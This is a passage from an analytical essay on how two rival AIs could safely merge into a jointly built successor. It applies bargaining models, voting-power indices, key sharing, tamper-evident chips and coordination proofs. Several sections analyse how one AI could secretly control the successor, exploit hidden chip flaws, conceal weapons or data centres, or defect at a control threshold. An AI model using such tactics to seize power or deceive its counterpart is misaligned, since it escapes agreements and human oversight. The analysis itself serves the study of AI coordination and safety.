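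Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, found that a gradual but persistent shift in power can also cause a war, sometimes only after a delay. Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so it identifies some situations that must end in war but doesn't prove that all the others are safe.

A schedule may have to be very slow to keep each shift in power acceptable to patient parties, but a merger that takes decades gives one AI time to design better weapons or improve its own software faster than its rival. A party that expects to fall behind may want to break off early, even if every transfer so far has gone to plan.

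### Trading away future strength

A rising power could address its rival's fears by giving up some of its future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) extends the usual model so that two states negotiate over military resources as well as territory. When the model assumes that these resources are useful only in war, the two states never fight, because the rising state can hand over enough of them to keep its odds of winning unchanged, however large or sudden the coming shift.

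States sometimes bargain like this. Chadefaux's examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. The agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Other sources of strength, such as experience, training and knowledge, are harder to transfer.

The bargain is harder because chips and power stations are useful in both peace and war. Chadefaux found that when the same resources provide both benefits and strength, peace can fail if one party is more patient than the other, even if the parties can divide everything and the balance of power, p, shifts continuously. Fearon had assumed that the parties were equally patient.

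In a two-period example, A holds 70 per cent of the resources but would win a war with probability 0.5. Each side would lose 0.05 by fighting. If A keeps 60 per cent in the first period, its chance of winning in the second falls to 0.37; if it keeps 55 per cent, to 0.3. In the second period, A can demand a share equal to its chance of winning plus 0.05, because B would rather give that up than fight.

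If both parties care equally about the two periods, A can keep 60 per cent. A then gets 0.60 + 0.42 = 1.02 in total and B gets 0.98, while each would get 0.95 from fighting. If B cares only about the first period, it won't let A keep more than 55 per cent, because it can get 0.45 by fighting. A then gets 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90, so it prefers to fight for 0.95.

Unequal patience can lead to war even when power doesn't shift. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) models wars that take time to decide. A weak and impatient party may fight a war it expects to lose because it can hold on to a large share in the meantime. In the model, this doesn't happen if the war ends at once or never ends, or if the parties are equally patient. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months might be impatient in this way, while its rival plans for centuries. Two AIs considering a merger would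 need to compare their time horizons as well as their power.

### Giving to a successor instead of a rival

In all these models, whatever B gives up goes to A, whereas in a merger it goes to the successor. Giving it to the successor roughly halves the immediate shift in the balance between the parties. If each starts with 100 units and B gives one to A, they hold 101 and 99. If B gives it to a successor that can't yet fight, they hold 100 and 99. A's next transfer then restores the balance, whereas concessions in Fearon's model usually keep shifting it in the same direction.

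But the protection weakens as the holdings shrink. Suppose both parties hand over one unit at a time, with B going first in each round. Just after B's transfer, A leads by 100 to 99 in the first round and by 2 to 1 near the end. If a is 3 in the formula above, A's chance of winning at that point rises from 51 per cent to 89 per cent. By then the successor, whose assets the winner could seize, holds nearly everything.

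If a completed merger gives each party half of the total value and a war would destroy 40 per cent of it, a party gains by breaching once its chance of winning passes 83 per cent. A reaches that level only when it holds 2 units and B holds 1. If a war would destroy just 10 per cent, the threshold falls to about 56 per cent, which A reaches when it still holds 13 units and B holds 12. Both parties can foresee this, so the merger unravels from that point.

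They can avoid such a large lead by handing over a fixed percentage of what they still hold. With one per cent per turn, starting from equal holdings, neither party's lead ever exceeds about 100 to 99. The halving schedule described earlier is much too coarse, because from its second turn onwards A's chance of winning would swing between 27 and 74 per cent with every transfer. That schedule seemed safe because the earlier model gave each asset a fixed value, whatever the other party held.

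The situation changes completely if the successor can fight. Suppose it joins the honest party against any party that commits a breach. If A commits the breach, it has to defeat the other two together. The table shows A's chance of doing so if A and the honest party started with equal assets and have transferred the same share of them.

| Share each party has transferred | A's share of all assets | A's chance of winning, a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 3 |
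|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 44% | 37.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% | 25% | 4% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 27% | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 19% | 5% | almost 0 |

Each transfer now makes a breach less attractive, and a steep curve helps the parties because fighting the successor becomes hopeless sooner. Under defence dominance, an AI that has handed over nine tenths of its assets might still have a 19 per cent chance of winning. That isn't enough to make a breach worthwhile when the merger is worth half of everything, but it could be enough for a party whose goals have only a small weight in the successor.

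Europe tried something similar after the Second World War. In 1951, France, West Germany and other countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two industries essential for war under a joint High Authority. Chadefaux notes that the Authority could fine members that broke the rules but couldn't force them to obey. But it could give early warning if a member began to divert steel to weapons. The members also wanted a common market, so the lasting peace between them doesn't by itself show that pooling the industries prevented a war. The Authority also never had to defend itself against a member, as a successor might have to.

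Outsiders complicate the handover. Chadefaux shows in a simplified model with three states that a concession can keep the peace with one neighbour but weaken the conceding state against another. If it would be weakened enough, the state prefers to fight the first neighbour. Two merging AIs would face the same problem if a third AI were watching, because assets held by an inactive successor can't be used to defend anyone.

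The successor itself can also upset the balance. Powell observes that when one of three actors changes sides, the balance between the other two can shift sharply, and cites a study of 30 civil wars in which changes in foreign support often came before the end of the fighting. Halfway through the merger in the table, A has 50 units and faces 150. If A had a hidden way to control the successor, it would have 150 units on its side and face only 50. With a = 3, its chance of winning would jump from 4 to 96 per cent without either party transferring anything at that moment.

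## Majorities, keys and other thresholds of control

A shareholder who goes from 50 to 51 per cent of a company's votes gains control of the company. Similarly, two merging AIs might transfer their assets in equal steps while control passes in one or two jumps. A threshold is a level of transferred resources at which control changes abruptly, and its danger depends mostly on who gains control when the parties cross it.

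### Counting votes

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). If voters join a proposal one at a time, one of them turns a losing side into a winning one. A voter's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that voter does so.

Suppose A and B each hold 50 of 100 votes and need more than half to decide anything. Neither can act without the other, so whoever joins second tips the outcome and each has an index of one half. Now each AI hands one vote to the successor at the same moment. The holdings are 49, 49 and 2, and any two of the three form a majority. Whoever joins second still tips the outcome, but each of the three is second in two of the six possible orders, so the successor has an index of one third with 2 per cent of the votes.

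The successor's index stays the same for the next 23 rounds. When the successor reaches exactly 50 votes, A and B can no longer outvote it together, and its index rises to two thirds. One round later it has 52 votes and an index of 1. A and B still hold 48 votes between them, but those votes can no longer change any outcome. The remaining 24 rounds don't affect control, so the last step, where the unravelling argument starts, is harmless.

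The parties can move the jumps by changing the number of votes needed for a decision.

| Votes held by the successor | Its index if 51 votes decide | If 67 votes decide | If all 100 votes decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 34 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 50 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 52 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 68 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A unanimity rule is the worst choice here because it brings back a sudden shift in control at the very end. A party can block every decision until it gives up its last vote, and it could demand large concessions for that vote.

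In this example, neither A nor B ever holds a majority, so neither can seize control by breaking off the merger just before a jump. Control passes from A and B jointly to the successor. From the midpoint on, they can no longer cancel the merger by agreement. This would matter to them only if they both came to regret the merger, perhaps because the successor turned out to be faulty.

The order of the transfers matters more. If A hands over its first vote before B does, A holds 49 votes, B holds 50 and the successor holds 1. B can now block any decision, and B and the successor can together outvote A. B's power index is two thirds and A's is one sixth, so A has lost two thirds of its voting power by giving up one vote. B could stop there and ask for better terms. A and B therefore have to transfer their first votes at the same time.

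A party with a hidden way to control the successor would gain even more. After the first round it would control 51 votes, its own 49 and the successor's 2. The parties would therefore have to finish checking the successor before giving it even a small first share.

The index also doesn't account for the voters' goals. A and B have conflicting goals, and whenever they vote against each other, the successor decides the outcome, even when it holds only its first slice. Its index value at that point is only a third.

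Control would pass more smoothly if the slices went to a crowd instead of a single successor. *Values of Large Games II* extends the theory to a few major players and an "ocean" of individually insignificant ones. With two equal AIs and a simple majority, the ocean as a whole has an index of one half as soon as it holds any votes. Its index stays at one half until it holds half the votes, then climbs gradually to 1. This removes the jump in the middle but makes the one at the start bigger. Shapley and Shubik had noticed that small shareholders have more power per share than two equally large ones, and thought such a situation "highly unstable". A successor running on a million chips would still vote as a single block, so the ocean model fits a merger only if the chips decide independently. Nobody would want them to do so in a machine meant to carry out one agreed compromise.

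### A treaty enforced by chips

Votes count only if something enforces the result. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, computer chips do this. An American AI called Safer-4 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 make a secret deal in July 2028. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because it is stronger. Neither trusts the other, so they jointly design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the deal, and hardware that can run only Consensus-1.

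Over several months, both countries then replace their old chips with the new ones. They upgrade their data centres gradually and at the same pace, so that neither can gain by backing out. They don't have to find every chip, because once a supermajority of the chips on both sides runs Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack would first have to defeat its own machines.

This is an incremental merger with a threshold, but the merger is incomplete because the American AIs go on advising their government afterwards. The story's other ending, in which Consensus-1 replaces both AIs and inherits the values of both, is closer to Dai's proposal. *AI 2027* is fiction and recommends neither ending. It also says that nobody could build an AI like Consensus-1 today, and that doing so would become easy only once developers knew how to give a superintelligence the goals they intended.

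An appendix gives the example of one side breaking off the merger when 30 per cent of the chips have been replaced. That side has to fight 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its adversary's. If each side started with 100 units, it has 70 against 130, or 35 per cent of the total. The table also covers other stages, and cases in which some or all of the new chips stay out of the fight.

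| Share of chips replaced on each side | Defector's share of the forces if no new chips fight | If only the rival's new chips fight | If all new chips fight the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 67% | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 5% |

Suppose the new chips in a country can't resist the old ones until they make up two thirds of the total. Just below that threshold, a defector can shut down its own new chips but still faces all of its rival's forces, so it has 25 per cent of the forces in the fight. Just above, it has 17 per cent, which makes a breach less attractive. Breaking off just before the threshold is therefore better than breaking off just after it, but worse than finishing the merger or breaking off at the start. If neither side wanted to fight before the first chip was replaced, neither should want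 to later, as long as the terms stay the same.

Keeping the two sides in step matters much more if the new chips stay neutral. Suppose A has replaced 60 per cent of its chips and B 66 per cent, and no new chips fight. A then has 40 units to B's 34. With an exponent of 3, as in the steeper curves of the previous section, A's chance of winning is about 62 per cent. That would be enough to tempt A if a war destroyed only a tenth of everything. So synchronised replacement does remove the incentive to renege in the story, but mostly because the new chips are loyal.

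A footnote suggests replacing the most important chips first, so that a breach has serious consequences early on. But if a tenth of the chips run the missile defences and the factories, control may pass once that tenth has been replaced, long before any supermajority. The parties would then need to exchange those few chips with great care, and they couldn't judge from a count of chips how far the transfer of power had gone.

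Chip factories pose a similar difficulty, because a side that can still make ordinary chips can rebuild what it gave up. In If Anyone Builds It's draft AI treaty, the notes to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* raise the concern that a country could join, build up a chip supply chain and then withdraw. They propose tighter limits on chip-making equipment than on chips, which last only a few years.

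### What the hardware would have to do

The chips in the story are tamper-evident, so anyone who interferes with them leaves traces. Those traces let the other side detect a breach but don't stop it. The chips also can't run any AI that doesn't comply with the treaty, which is a much stronger property.

The weaker property seems within reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of tamper-evident chips as high and estimates that they will take one to five years. The methods it lists are seals, video surveillance and possibly remote checks of what a chip is running, and it notes that someone still has to punish violators. Ordinary inspection wouldn't be enough because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, neither permitted nor forbidden computations leave physical traces in a data centre.

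A more ambitious design adds a second processor to each AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure, to report on what the chip does or to block forbidden uses. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, provided nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, asked whether rival states would keep to an agreement built on such chips. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. A side that breaks it first restarts the race and wins with probability p. Winning is worth V, losing is worth nothing, and with probability D the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Neither side gains by a breach if

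V × (1 − D) × p < 1

| Value of winning (V) | Chance of catastrophe (D) | Highest chance of winning (p) at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 2 | 40% | 83% |

Aarne and Petrie consider V = 1.5 reasonable for states, which may care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. That seems too low for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If an even merger gives it half of everything, winning it all is worth twice as much, so V is 2 and the limit falls to 56 per cent when D is 10 per cent. The model also implies that a breach is never worthwhile, even for a side that is certain to win, if D exceeds 1 − 1/V, which is a third when V is 1.5. (Their report gives this threshold as 1/V, which matches its formula only when V is 2.) Aarne and Petrie admit that the model exaggerates the stability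 of such agreements here, since a side that was sure of winning could slow down and avoid the catastrophe.

The value of p depends on the hardware. If the chips only report what they do, each side can drop the agreement as soon as it detects a breach by the other, and p stays close to 50 per cent. If the chips enforce the rules, one side might secretly find a flaw that frees its own chips while its rival's remain restricted, and p could be much higher. That side could also refuse to approve the update that would let its rival recover. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based on verification are probably more stable than those based on enforcement. They make an exception for a world in which a few hours of rule-breaking could win everything. They found that implausible for now, but it is less implausible for two superintelligences.

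Agreements based on chips that only report are more stable, but merging AIs can't rely on them to the end. Such chips leave each party free to take everything back, and a merger must end up irrevocable. At some point the parties must switch to hardware that binds them. Any party that knows of a flaw in that hardware gains a large advantage at that moment, even if resources have moved evenly until then.

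### Keys that need a quorum

Control over weapons or computers can also depend on cryptographic keys. In a k-of-n scheme, a form of the secret sharing described earlier, any k of the dealer's n shares are enough to recover the key. A party with k − 1 shares has no information about the key, but can recover all of it with one more share.

In the simplest case, recovering the secret takes two shares. The dealer draws a straight line on a graph so that it crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret, then gives each holder a different point on the line. Someone with one point can draw a line through it to any height on the axis, so every secret remains as likely as before. A second point fixes the line and so reveals the secret. To require a larger number of shares, k, the dealer uses a curve that takes k points to fix.

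Suppose A and B each hold 50 of 100 shares in the key to a joint arsenal, and 67 shares open it. They pass shares to the successor one at a time. The successor has no access to the arsenal with 66 shares and full access with 67. Smaller steps wouldn't make this change gradual, because the scheme doesn't allow partial access. But neither A nor B ever holds more than 50 shares, so the jump at 67 gives neither of them a reason to break off the merger.

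The important step comes earlier, when each AI hands over its 17th share and loses its veto. A party with at least 34 shares can block the use of the key, because the others hold no more than 66. If A hands over its 17th share first, it has 33 shares while B still has 34, and B can refuse to continue unless it gets a better deal. As with the first votes, the parties can avoid this by exchanging those two shares at the same moment.

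A party can copy a key share like any other data, so A gives up its share in a transfer only if the share is stored in hardware that can use it but never reveal it. The keys can therefore be trusted only as far as that hardware resists tampering.

Aarne and Petrie discuss k-of-n approval for changing the rules on AI chips. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change, because otherwise the other approvers could impose rules on them. Their basic design requires every approver to sign a new set of rules, which expires after perhaps three months. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, the chips lock down, unless some fraction of the approvers extends the old rules. If the required fraction is high, a few approvers can threaten to lock down everyone's chips by refusing an extension. If it is low, an approver could accept stricter rules in public and secretly extend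 the old ones for its own data centres.

With two AIs, the rule can require only one signature or both. If one is enough, either AI can cheat alone. If both are required, either can refuse to sign until the other meets its demands. Giving the successor a key makes a two-of-three rule possible, which has the same structure as the vote after the first slice. Aarne and Petrie also suggest letting chips fall back on a limited set of approved uses instead of locking down. That would reduce what anyone could gain by withholding a signature, though they think early versions of the technology couldn't do this.

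### A few hidden weapons

The jumps in voting and key-sharing come well before the end, but nuclear disarmament may have one right at the end. Blair and colleagues (2010) modelled cuts by the United States and Russia and found that each could go down to 1,000 warheads, on no more than 500 deployed launchers, without weakening its security. This result held even with fairly extensive missile defences. They wrote that deeper cuts would depend on more conditions, including relations between the two countries and the precision of long-range weapons.

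The last cuts seem different because a hidden stock of fixed size gives a larger relative advantage as declared stocks shrink. If one side secretly keeps 10 warheads, it has 1,010 against 1,000 at the level that Blair and colleagues studied, 110 against 100 at a declared level of 100, and 20 against 10 at a declared level of 10. At zero, it has a monopoly. Handing over a fixed percentage at each turn kept the balance steady in the previous section, but it doesn't help here because nobody can take a percentage of a stock they don't know about.

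Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, thought such cheating would be easy. Enough plutonium for a bomb fits in a freezer or at the bottom of a well, and a responsible government would have to assume that others had hidden some. Countries would also still know how to build weapons. Schelling thought it was useful to ask how many weapons a country could produce and how soon, so "zero" never means that nobody can have a bomb. He described "a nervous world" in which the former nuclear powers would race to rebuild in a serious crisis, and whoever got the first few weapons would use them to coerce the others or to destroy their laboratories.

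The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that a handful of nuclear weapons are little use for defeating armies. It argued that countries would give up their last weapons only if they already accepted this, and that they would first set up a conventional force that could respond quickly to violations. They would then have less reason to rearm in a crisis, and less reason to panic if a rival did. The argument about enforcement is stronger than the one about armies, because a few bombs could still destroy a few cities, and a government might give in to that threat even if its army was safe. An enforcer strong enough to act anyway would make the threat less effective.

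Two AIs that destroyed their weapons before merging would face Schelling's problem, possibly in a worse form. Schelling allowed that fear of a whistle-blower might deter a government from hiding plutonium, but a hidden data centre run entirely by copies of one AI would have no staff who might report it.

But a merger can transfer weapons instead of destroying them. If both arsenals of 1,000 warheads go to the successor, a party that hid 10 faces about 2,000 at the end, instead of the zero it would face after disarmament. *AI 2027* applies the same reasoning to hidden data centres. Either side can easily conceal some, but once most of its infrastructure runs the new AI, the AI will use that infrastructure to search for them. In a merger, the successor that receives the weapons is the enforcer, which disarming countries would have to create from nothing. It still has to be able to use the weapons,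 and 10 warheads may be enough for blackmail even against 2,000.

### Thresholds that nobody can locate

In most real cases the parties won't know where the threshold lies, which some would say makes it harmless. Suppose control is equally likely to jump at any of 1,000 steps. A party that picks one step at which to break off has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking the right one. If it gains 100 by catching the jump and loses 2 by breaking off, as in the earlier examples, its average gain is 0.1, far less than the loss. Neither party breaks off, and the merger passes the threshold without anyone noticing.

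The argument depends on the last few words. If the parties can tell that they haven't yet crossed the threshold, fewer steps remain where it could be, so the chance of crossing it rises with each step.

| Step | Chance that the jump comes now, if it hasn't come yet | Average gain from breaking off, before the cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 501 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 901 | 1% | 1 |
| 951 | 2% | 2 |
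| 991 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 |

After step 951, a party may hold back for a while for fear of losing the remaining transfers. But at step 1,000 no transfers remain, both parties know exactly where the jump is, and the merger unravels from there. So ignorance protects the parties only if they can't tell, even afterwards, whether control has passed, as in the coin-tossing procedure with a hidden round. That might be possible if the successor gave no sign of its growing power, but it's hard to imagine two AIs that don't keep estimating who would win a fight.

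Tests that risk little would undermine the argument even sooner. A party could delay a shipment by an hour, check whether the delay had given it control, and then apologise and carry on. If it loses nothing by testing, it can test at every step and is certain to find the threshold. A party therefore has to lose a lot every time it breaks off, even when the break looks like an accident. This conflicts with the leniency that honest mistakes call for.

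The objection that worries me least in theory and most in practice is that one party may simply know more.

A might have built the network that decides the outcome, found a flaw in the chips or run better simulations of a war. B then thinks each of 1,000 steps carries a 0.1 per cent risk, but A knows the only step at which it can take everything, and it cooperates perfectly until then.

B can allow for the chance, q, that A knows of a jump in A's favour, even if B can't tell whether A does. In the merger model, a completed merger leaves B 50 better off, and a successful betrayal could leave it 100 worse off. Merging is therefore worth the risk to B when 50 × (1 − q) is greater than 100 × q, which means that q is below a third. Adding more steps doesn't reduce q, because A needs a jump at only one of them.

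Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have suspected the National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses. To address such suspicions, they suggest that rivals design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. Each bloc could also supply its own security processor for every device, and the device would lock down if the two processors disagreed. A flaw known to only one side would then compromise only one of the processors.

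Joint review works best when the merging AIs are equally capable, which they may not be. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI is far more intelligent than the Chinese one when they agree on their successor. The weaker AI would be looking for traps in a design that its rival understands better. It would do well to insist on a threshold that both can calculate, such as a 67-share key, where control jumps to the successor and neither parent can reach the threshold first.

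## Whether switching on the successor is a single step

A jointly held key does nothing for a merger until the successor is running and can use it. Activation is when the successor starts to run and can act on the world. It covers five separate events, though it looks like a single step because a program either runs or it doesn't. The two AIs fix the successor's design, start the program, give it authority over real assets, lose the power to take that authority back, and shut themselves down.

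The rival AIs can spread out the design work as much as they like. Until assets move, a party that walks away takes only what it has learned about its rival, though that could be valuable. In the 2017 LessWrong exchange, one participant noted that a party might have to reveal its successor's source code to make its promises visible, which would also give away its secrets.

The parties can't partly start the successor, but they can start it while it owns nothing. They could run it for a month on a few sealed machines, test it, and delete it if they don't like the results. Authority is easier to divide, since the successor can manage one power station before it manages ten.

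The power to revoke can fade gradually. Taking back a factory might require a day's notice at first, then a week's, then a year's. At some point the notice is too long for the power to be useful in a war. Once the successor is strong enough to refuse, the notice period no longer matters. In *AI 2027*, the successor reaches that point when it runs on a supermajority of the chips.

An AI can also shrink from a million chips to one before it shuts down, but shutting down the last copy is still a single step, and a rival would find it very hard to rule out a hidden copy. The 2017 sketch put both shutdowns at the end, which seemed the obvious moment to cheat. The risk at that point depends on what the last copy can still do. If it has no weapons, money or keys, it has no means of breaking the deal, and the successor could even let it keep running.

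### The same merger in two orders

An example shows how much depends on when the program starts. Suppose A and B have 50 units each and take turns handing over one unit, with B going first. A completed merger is worth 50 to each. A fight destroys a fifth of everything, and the winner takes the remaining 80. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources active in the fight.

Suppose first that the successor is already running and joins the loyal party against a cheat, as in the earlier tables. An AI that has transferred a share s of its assets then commands only

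(1 − s) / 2

of all the force, so a breach is worth 40 × (1 − s) to it. That amount falls steadily towards zero.

In the other order, the successor stays dormant until the end. Until then, the assets the parties have handed over sit in an undefended pool of 100 × s units, and whoever wins a fight also takes the pool. The table shows A's temptation just after B has made a transfer, when A could refuse to match it.

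| A still holds | B still holds | A's temptation if the successor is running | A's temptation if it is dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | −10 | −9.6 |
| 25 | 24 | −30 | −9.2 |
| 10 | 9 | −42 | −7.9 |
| 2 | 1 | −48.4 | +3.3 |
| 1 | 0 | −49.2 | +30 |

If the successor is dormant, the most is at stake in the last step. A holds one active unit, B holds none, and nobody guards the other 99. Making the last unit a thousand times smaller wouldn't help, because A would still face no opposition. The last step is therefore decisive in the strict sense, and the merger unravels from it.

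The parties could also switch on the successor halfway, when each still holds 25 units. The value of a breach would then drop suddenly from about 40 to about 20 for both, making cheating less attractive. Neither party has a reason to break off just before the switch-on either, since the roughly 40 it would get is less than the 50 it expects from the merger.

So activation can be a single step and still be harmless, if it comes early. The illustration assumes a great deal, though:

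- The successor is sound, meaning that it does what both parties agreed, and neither of them can capture it.
- It notices a breach at once and can tell who committed it.
- It fights as well with the transferred assets as their old owners did.
- Power is proportional to resources, with no single holding that decides a war.
- No third AI is waiting to attack.

The merger depends most on the assumption about soundness. If A secretly controls the successor, A's share of the force after a breach is (1 + s)/2, and A gains by cheating once each side has transferred more than a quarter of its assets. Even if A isn't certain of controlling the successor, it gains from a breach halfway through the merger if it is more than 75 per cent confident, and at the end if it is more than 62.5 per cent confident. The last step is therefore dangerous again if one party might capture the running successor. The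 same figures apply if A can't control the successor but can fool it into thinking that B cheated.

### Why both can't let go at once

If the successor must stay dormant, the parties might try to release their last units at the same instant, so that neither is ever armed while the other is defenceless. They would have to agree on the instant and be sure the agreement held.

Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, or the two generals problem. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. So General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. But B won't attack without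 knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that too.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a proof that no number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack. Suppose that some plan works when k + 1 messages arrive, but that no plan works with only k. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan rules out one general attacking alone, the other must attack even if the last message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary and k would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. By the same reasoning, the generals can do without every other message too, but with no messages B doesn't know about the attack. *Common knowledge revisited* states the result as a guarantee that, under any correct procedure, neither general ever attacks.

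The proof removes messages one at a time from the end, much as unravelling removes steps. But the generals want the same thing and aren't tempted to cheat; uncertainty about whether messages arrive is enough to stop them. To act together they need common knowledge, which means that both know of the attack, both know that both know, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one level of this knowledge.

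In practice people accept a small risk of a mismatch, and the smallest possible risk is now known. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, proved that if any message may fail to arrive, R rounds of messages leave a risk of at least 1/R. A method from the 1990s achieves this minimum. One party secretly draws a number between 1 and R and attaches it to its messages. Each party counts the levels of knowledge it has reached, and at the end it acts only if its count is at least the secret number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the parties disagree only if the secret number equals the higher count.

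The lower limit on the risk of a mismatch arises for the same reason as Cleve's limit on coin tossing. A party must never act if no messages arrive and always act if all of them do, so its chance of acting has to climb from 0 to 1 in R stages, and no stage can be larger than the risk of a mismatch. The limit is much lower if at least one message gets through in every round. It then shrinks by a factor of three with each extra round, though Lehnherr and Rajsbaum don't give a method that reaches it.

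With 1,000 rounds, an AI would have at most a 0.1 per cent risk of letting go alone, which lowers the 50 units it expects from the merger by about 0.05. That seems acceptable, but the method only protects honest parties from an unreliable connection. B can still cheat by sending every message on time and then keeping its last unit.

### A third party that the rivals build themselves

Trading goods poses a similar problem. In a fair exchange, either both sides receive what they expect or neither gains anything. *Fair Exchange in Strand Spaces* (2009) restates a long-known result that two parties can't guarantee this without a trusted third party, unless they leave something to chance. In the "optimistic" version that *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes, the traders deal directly, and one calls in the third party only if the other fails to deliver. The third party must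 then have enough leverage to make the defaulter comply.

Two AIs that control everything have no outside third party to rely on, but they may be able to build one. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) describes a tamper-resistant component in a payment device that acts as a proxy for a third party by carrying out that party's instructions wherever the device is. A jointly built successor could play the same role for the AIs. It would also avoid part of the generals' problem. Halpern and Moses point out that for processors sharing a single memory, whatever everyone knows is common knowledge. If both AIs release their last units by making entries in one machine, the machine can execute both entries or neither. The change would still have to reach distant factories and weapons by message.

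### A successor that serves whoever kept the deal

The conditional successor that Dai proposed in 2009 makes the simultaneous release unnecessary. It pursues the joint goal only if both parties transfer their resources. If only one does, it acts for that party.

Using the numbers of the illustration, and supposing that a failed merger leads to a fight between equals, the parties can expect:

| | B transfers | B holds back |
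|---|---|---|
| A transfers | 50 each | 40 each |
| A holds back | 40 each | 40 each |

If B holds back, A gets 40 whether or not it transfers. If B transfers, A gets 50 by transferring too and 40 by holding back. A never does worse by transferring, so it can go first, and B then gets 10 less if it doesn't follow. The merger therefore has no decisive step even if each party hands over everything in a single transfer, and the parties don't need to transfer in tiny increments or use a shared clock.

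In the 2009 discussion, a critic objected that the new machine couldn't depart from A's wishes until B's handover had certainly taken place, and saw no secure way to make the two handovers a single step. Dai's design answers most of this objection. The machine follows A's wishes until B's assets arrive, so A loses nothing by waiting. But from the start, A must give up any means of overriding the machine. Otherwise A could keep it following A's wishes after the assets arrive.

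The critic also pointed out that somebody has to observe that authority has been transferred, and that everyone who owes allegiance to A or B has to accept it. A's allies might include people, or machines so far away that a signal takes hours to reach them. Alliances and other indivisible assets cause another problem. If an alliance lapses when A hands over its assets, the successor can't act exactly as A would have, because A would still have had the ally. The party that goes first then suffers a loss that its rival may never have to match.

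B also helped to build the machine that now guards A's assets and knows its weak points, which could reduce A's strength in a fight. In this example, the design can tolerate a loss of up to two fifths of that strength. B gains by holding back only if its chance of winning rises above 62.5 per cent, which happens when A's 50 units fight worse than 30 would have in A's own hands. The design would tolerate a smaller loss if the chance of winning depended more steeply on strength.

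A more awkward problem arises if the transfers take time. Suppose A has handed over all 50 of its units and B has handed over 49 of its 50. If the successor will act for A with all 99 units should B fail to complete, A has a strong incentive to sabotage B's last shipment. To prevent this, the successor would have to keep the two sets of assets apart until both transfers were complete, using A's assets for A and B's for B. No assets would change sides before then, and the sudden change would take place inside a machine that both parties had already checked.

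The parties therefore have to rely entirely on the check. A machine that must imitate A, imitate B or pursue a compromise, depending on the facts, is harder to verify than one with a single goal. The parties also won't see it pursue the compromise on a large scale until it is too late to object.

### Sharing authority and drawing lots

The parties could instead transfer authority gradually, letting the successor decide one joint question in a hundred, then two, until it decides them all. If they pick the questions by lot, neither party can keep the important ones for itself. This works well for routine decisions, of which there may be thousands a day, but badly if one decision, such as whether to fire the missiles, matters more than the rest together. When the successor holds 5 per cent of the authority, it has a 5 per cent chance of making that decision. Even then, a party that dislikes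 the answer can ignore it, because the parties still control nearly everything.

If a lottery settles the successor's goal, as in the steel example, the loser may break off after the draw, so the draw must come late in the transfers. In the illustration, the loser can expect 40 × (1 − s) from a breach even when the successor is already running, where s is the share of its assets each party has handed over. Halfway through the transfers, that is 20. If the loser also forfeits a fixed 2 by breaking off, as in earlier examples, the draw is safe only once each party has handed over 95 per cent of its assets.

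Many small draws would make each defeat less painful. In the steel example, A and B could draw separately for each of the 100 tons, with A having a 70% chance of winning each ton and B a 30% chance. Neither would lose more than a ton on any draw, and A would get between 61 and 79 tons about 95% of the time, instead of all or nothing.

Some goals can't be divided like this. In an old example from the debates about merging, two AIs each care only about turning at least 60 per cent of the universe into their favourite product. A single even draw gives each a 50 per cent chance of success. If they draw separately for each hundredth of the universe, each has less than a 3 per cent chance of winning 60 or more, so usually both will fail. These AIs need one large draw, so they need to finish the handover first.

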